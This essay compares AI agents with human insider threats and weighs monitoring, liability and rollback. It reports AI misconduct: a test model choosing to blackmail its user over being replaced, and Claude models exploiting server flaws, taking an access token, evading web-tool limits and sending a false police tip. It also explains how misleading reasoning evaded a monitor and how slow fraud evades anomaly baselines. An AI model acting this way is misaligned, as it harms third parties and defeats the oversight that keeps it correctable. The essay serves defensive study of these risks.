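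A simple model from the economics of crime shows which parts of a worker's decision an employer can influence. Let B be the bribe, q the chance of getting caught, and L what the worker would then lose. A worker who cares only about money accepts if

B > q × L.

Suppose someone offers a support worker a £2,000 bribe, and the worker has a 10% chance of being caught and losing a job worth £15,000 to them. The expected loss is £1,500, so the bribe is worth taking. If better monitoring doubles the chance of being caught, the expected loss rises to £3,000 and the bribe is no longer worth taking. Higher pay and the threat of prison both increase what the worker stands to lose. Real people don't always calculate this way. Many would refuse any bribe out of loyalty or conscience, while someone with pressing debts or a violent creditor might accept one worth far less than the expected loss.

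The refund agent has no use for a bribe, and it can't lose wages or go to prison. An attacker could still email it a promise of a million pounds, and this might change the model's output, since models learn from text in which people respond to such offers. The offer would then be a form of prompt injection, because it is only persuasive text. The attacker would never have to pay, whereas the criminals in the Coinbase case had to find willing workers and give them something they wanted.

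Threats work much as offers do. Martin and Mercer describe a test in which a model had to choose between blackmailing its user and accepting its own replacement. It chose blackmail, though they consider the test contrived. Anthropic's alignment researchers have since described simulated deployments in which models acted against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. These results suggest that some models produce behaviour that looks motivated, and that an attacker might exploit it with a well-chosen threat. But a threat doesn't give the attacker the lasting hold that a blackmailer has over an employee, because unless the agent saves a note about the threat, it handles the next customer's email without any record of it.

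Employers can't buy an agent's loyalty either. Martin and Mercer wonder whether a prompt telling a model that it is a happy employee, loyal to its employer, would make it more trustworthy. They don't test the idea, and a stranger's email could contradict the prompt. An agent won't steal out of resentment over a missed promotion, though. This removes a common human motive, but outsiders can still use every route they have for deceiving agents.

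### Deterring the attacker and holding the operator liable

Deterrence can still work on the person who writes the hostile email. Martin and Mercer suggest convincing outsiders that any attempt to plant, recruit or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. Attackers weigh their gains against the chance of getting caught, which is probably lower when the target is an agent. Someone who offers a support worker money risks being reported to the employer or the police, while someone who sends an injection to the refund agent takes that risk only if the company is looking for injections.

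There is little evidence that deterrence works here. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, two months after Australian police charged two alleged leaders of the group blamed for the first attack. This one case doesn't show how many other people the charges deterred.

The law can also put pressure on the company that runs the agent. In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the employee may be liable too. Only the people and organisations around an agent can pay for harm it causes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was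 only about C$800, the decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot had no power to move money. It is much less clear how courts will divide responsibility when an agent's operator, model developer and tool supplier have all contributed to a loss.

Liability gives the company a reason to pay for caps, tests and monitoring, though it won't change the refund agent's behaviour directly. For the company to act on that reason, someone inside it has to be responsible for the agent. This is a matter of governance, one of Martin and Mercer's foundations. They observe that few personnel-security specialists think about AI and few AI experts think about insiders. The household-goods company could easily have a manager who answers for its clerks and an engineer who keeps the agent running, but nobody who decides whether the agent should still have its access.

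### What a company can record

Employers monitor staff with software that learns how each person normally uses the company's systems and flags anything unusual. Other software looks for sensitive data leaving the network. In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring caught some of the bribed workers opening records without a business reason. Coinbase dismissed them, but the criminals already had the data. Reuters reported that one worker in India, employed by a contractor, had photographed a work screen with a personal phone, which software on a company network can't detect.

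Unlike a human worker, an agent has no personal phone for copying data, so any data it steals has to leave through a tool. The harness can log every tool call, along with the full context window and any reasoning the model wrote before acting.

Investigators can also rerun an AI agent's decision with different evidence. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI incident, changing the evidence it saw each time. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators can ask a human worker what they would have done if an email had been worded differently, but they can't rerun the decision to check the answer.

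The model's written reasoning is less reliable than the record of its actions. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Martin and Mercer make the same point about people, who can give a sincere and sensible explanation that has little to do with why they acted.

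Misleading reasoning can also defeat an automated monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In tests, Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The original runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. But Anthropic ran these tests knowing what the monitors needed to catch, and the next incident may look different.

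### What counts as normal for an agent

Anomaly detection needs a baseline of normal behaviour. Suppose the refund agent pays 15 refunds on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4, and the company sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 27 refunds. An attacker who tries to collect 50 refunds in one afternoon will set it off, but one who adds three a day raises the average to 18 and will usually go unnoticed. If the attacker began before the company measured the baseline, the baseline will include the false refunds.

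A clerk's habits change slowly, so an old record of normal behaviour remains useful, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight when the company installs a new model or edits its instructions. The company then has to measure normal behaviour again. It can also run a test that is impossible with people, giving the same email to a second copy of the agent with an empty memory. If the first copy makes the payment requested in the email and the second refuses, the first copy's saved notes are an obvious place to look for the cause.

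Harmful actions can be so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. After the July disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of a model's work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. That is roughly one run in 69 million. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless transcripts would have raised about 48,000 false alarms.

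A complete record also helps only if someone examines the right part of it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the AI also had internet access. That set included an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff.

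Employers also rely on colleagues to notice odd behaviour and report it in confidence. Martin and Mercer propose an equivalent for AI, in which models from different vendors check each other's outputs. This should reduce the risk that the checker repeats the first model's mistake, though Martin and Mercer present no results. A human colleague may also notice something nobody thought to ask about, such as a clerk who has started working alone at night.

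Privacy law limits how closely an employer may watch staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose employer had read his personal messages on a work account. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union generally requires employers to tell staff about monitoring and keep it proportionate. The refund agent has no privacy to protect, but its logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the company can't keep everything forever. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, someone investigating a suspicious refund in June won't be able to find the March email that planted the false note.

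### The false police tip

Companies that search their logs only for signs of an attacker will miss harm that an agent does on its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on servers, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic does not indicate that anyone had deceived or corrupted the models.

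The best-known case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model reached a police page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for public tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. It then submitted the form without a name or contact details.

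Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not forbidden it to submit forms. A person testing websites would be very unlikely to need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it said this view could change.

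Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. One model couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw in a script there to run commands on the university's server. Another took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required fee.

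Anthropic did not discover the false tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. The company told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or 8 October by its own. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had known nothing about the tip until then, and that when they checked the website's records they found it marked as spam. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal, but in this case that was partly because the police website's spam filter caught the tip and no investigator received it.

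The tip shows a weakness in relying on outsiders to report problems. A customer who receives a strange email from the refund agent can complain to the company whose name is on it, but the police had an anonymous message with nothing to connect it to Anthropic, so only Anthropic could find the mistake.

### Suspension, rollback and replacement

When an employer suspects a clerk of fraud, it usually suspends the clerk, cancels their access and investigates. This takes time, partly because the clerk may be innocent and has a right to reply. But a company can stop an AI agent at once without treating it unfairly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops models during tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

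Suspending an agent can be more disruptive than suspending one clerk, because every copy may have the same fault. After finding the actions it reported in October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. If the household-goods company suspended every copy of its agent, nobody would answer its customers unless it had kept some clerks.

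The company can roll back the model or the instructions as well as the memory, but the earlier version may have the same fault or a worse one. The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment involved four different models, the oldest being an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Switching to another developer's model is more like hiring someone new, because the company has to repeat its tests and establish a new baseline.

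Before doing any of this, the company needs to save the agent's context window, its notes and the exact versions of everything it was using, because a restart may destroy the evidence. The company also has to deal with what the agent has already done. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police only after finishing a technical review, which took more than a week. A company could instead warn the people affected as soon as it finds a problem and send the details later.

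### Whether the comparison with employees misleads

Martin and Mercer themselves write that humans and AI systems differ so much that any comparison is dangerous. One danger, they warn, is that people may trust a model too much because it is nearly always right, and so miss the one serious falsehood.

The comparison also encourages people to explain a model's actions by its beliefs and motives. In July, Anthropic accepted its models' written claims that they had believed they were in a simulation, and it had to correct itself about six weeks later. Talk of a rogue employee can also draw attention away from whoever set up the job. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An engineer who treated the model as untrusted code would have checked the connection without needing to judge the model's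 character.

Martin and Mercer reply that biologists learned more than a century ago to be wary of ascribing human traits to animals, but later found that other species do have complex social relationships and solve new problems. A careful comparison can suggest what to look for, even when the underlying causes are quite different. This defence is reasonable if someone then tests the suggestion, but few people have done so. Martin and Mercer's own proposals, such as personality tests for models and checks by rival vendors' models, remain largely untried as protection against insiders.

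Comparing an agent with ordinary software can also mislead. An ordinary program that can't reach a tool usually reports an error and stops, but the model that couldn't reach the university's tool broke into the server. A manager who has dealt with overzealous staff might have foreseen something like this sooner than an engineer. But that manager probably wouldn't have thought to forbid the false police tip, because nobody has to tell an employee not to send one.
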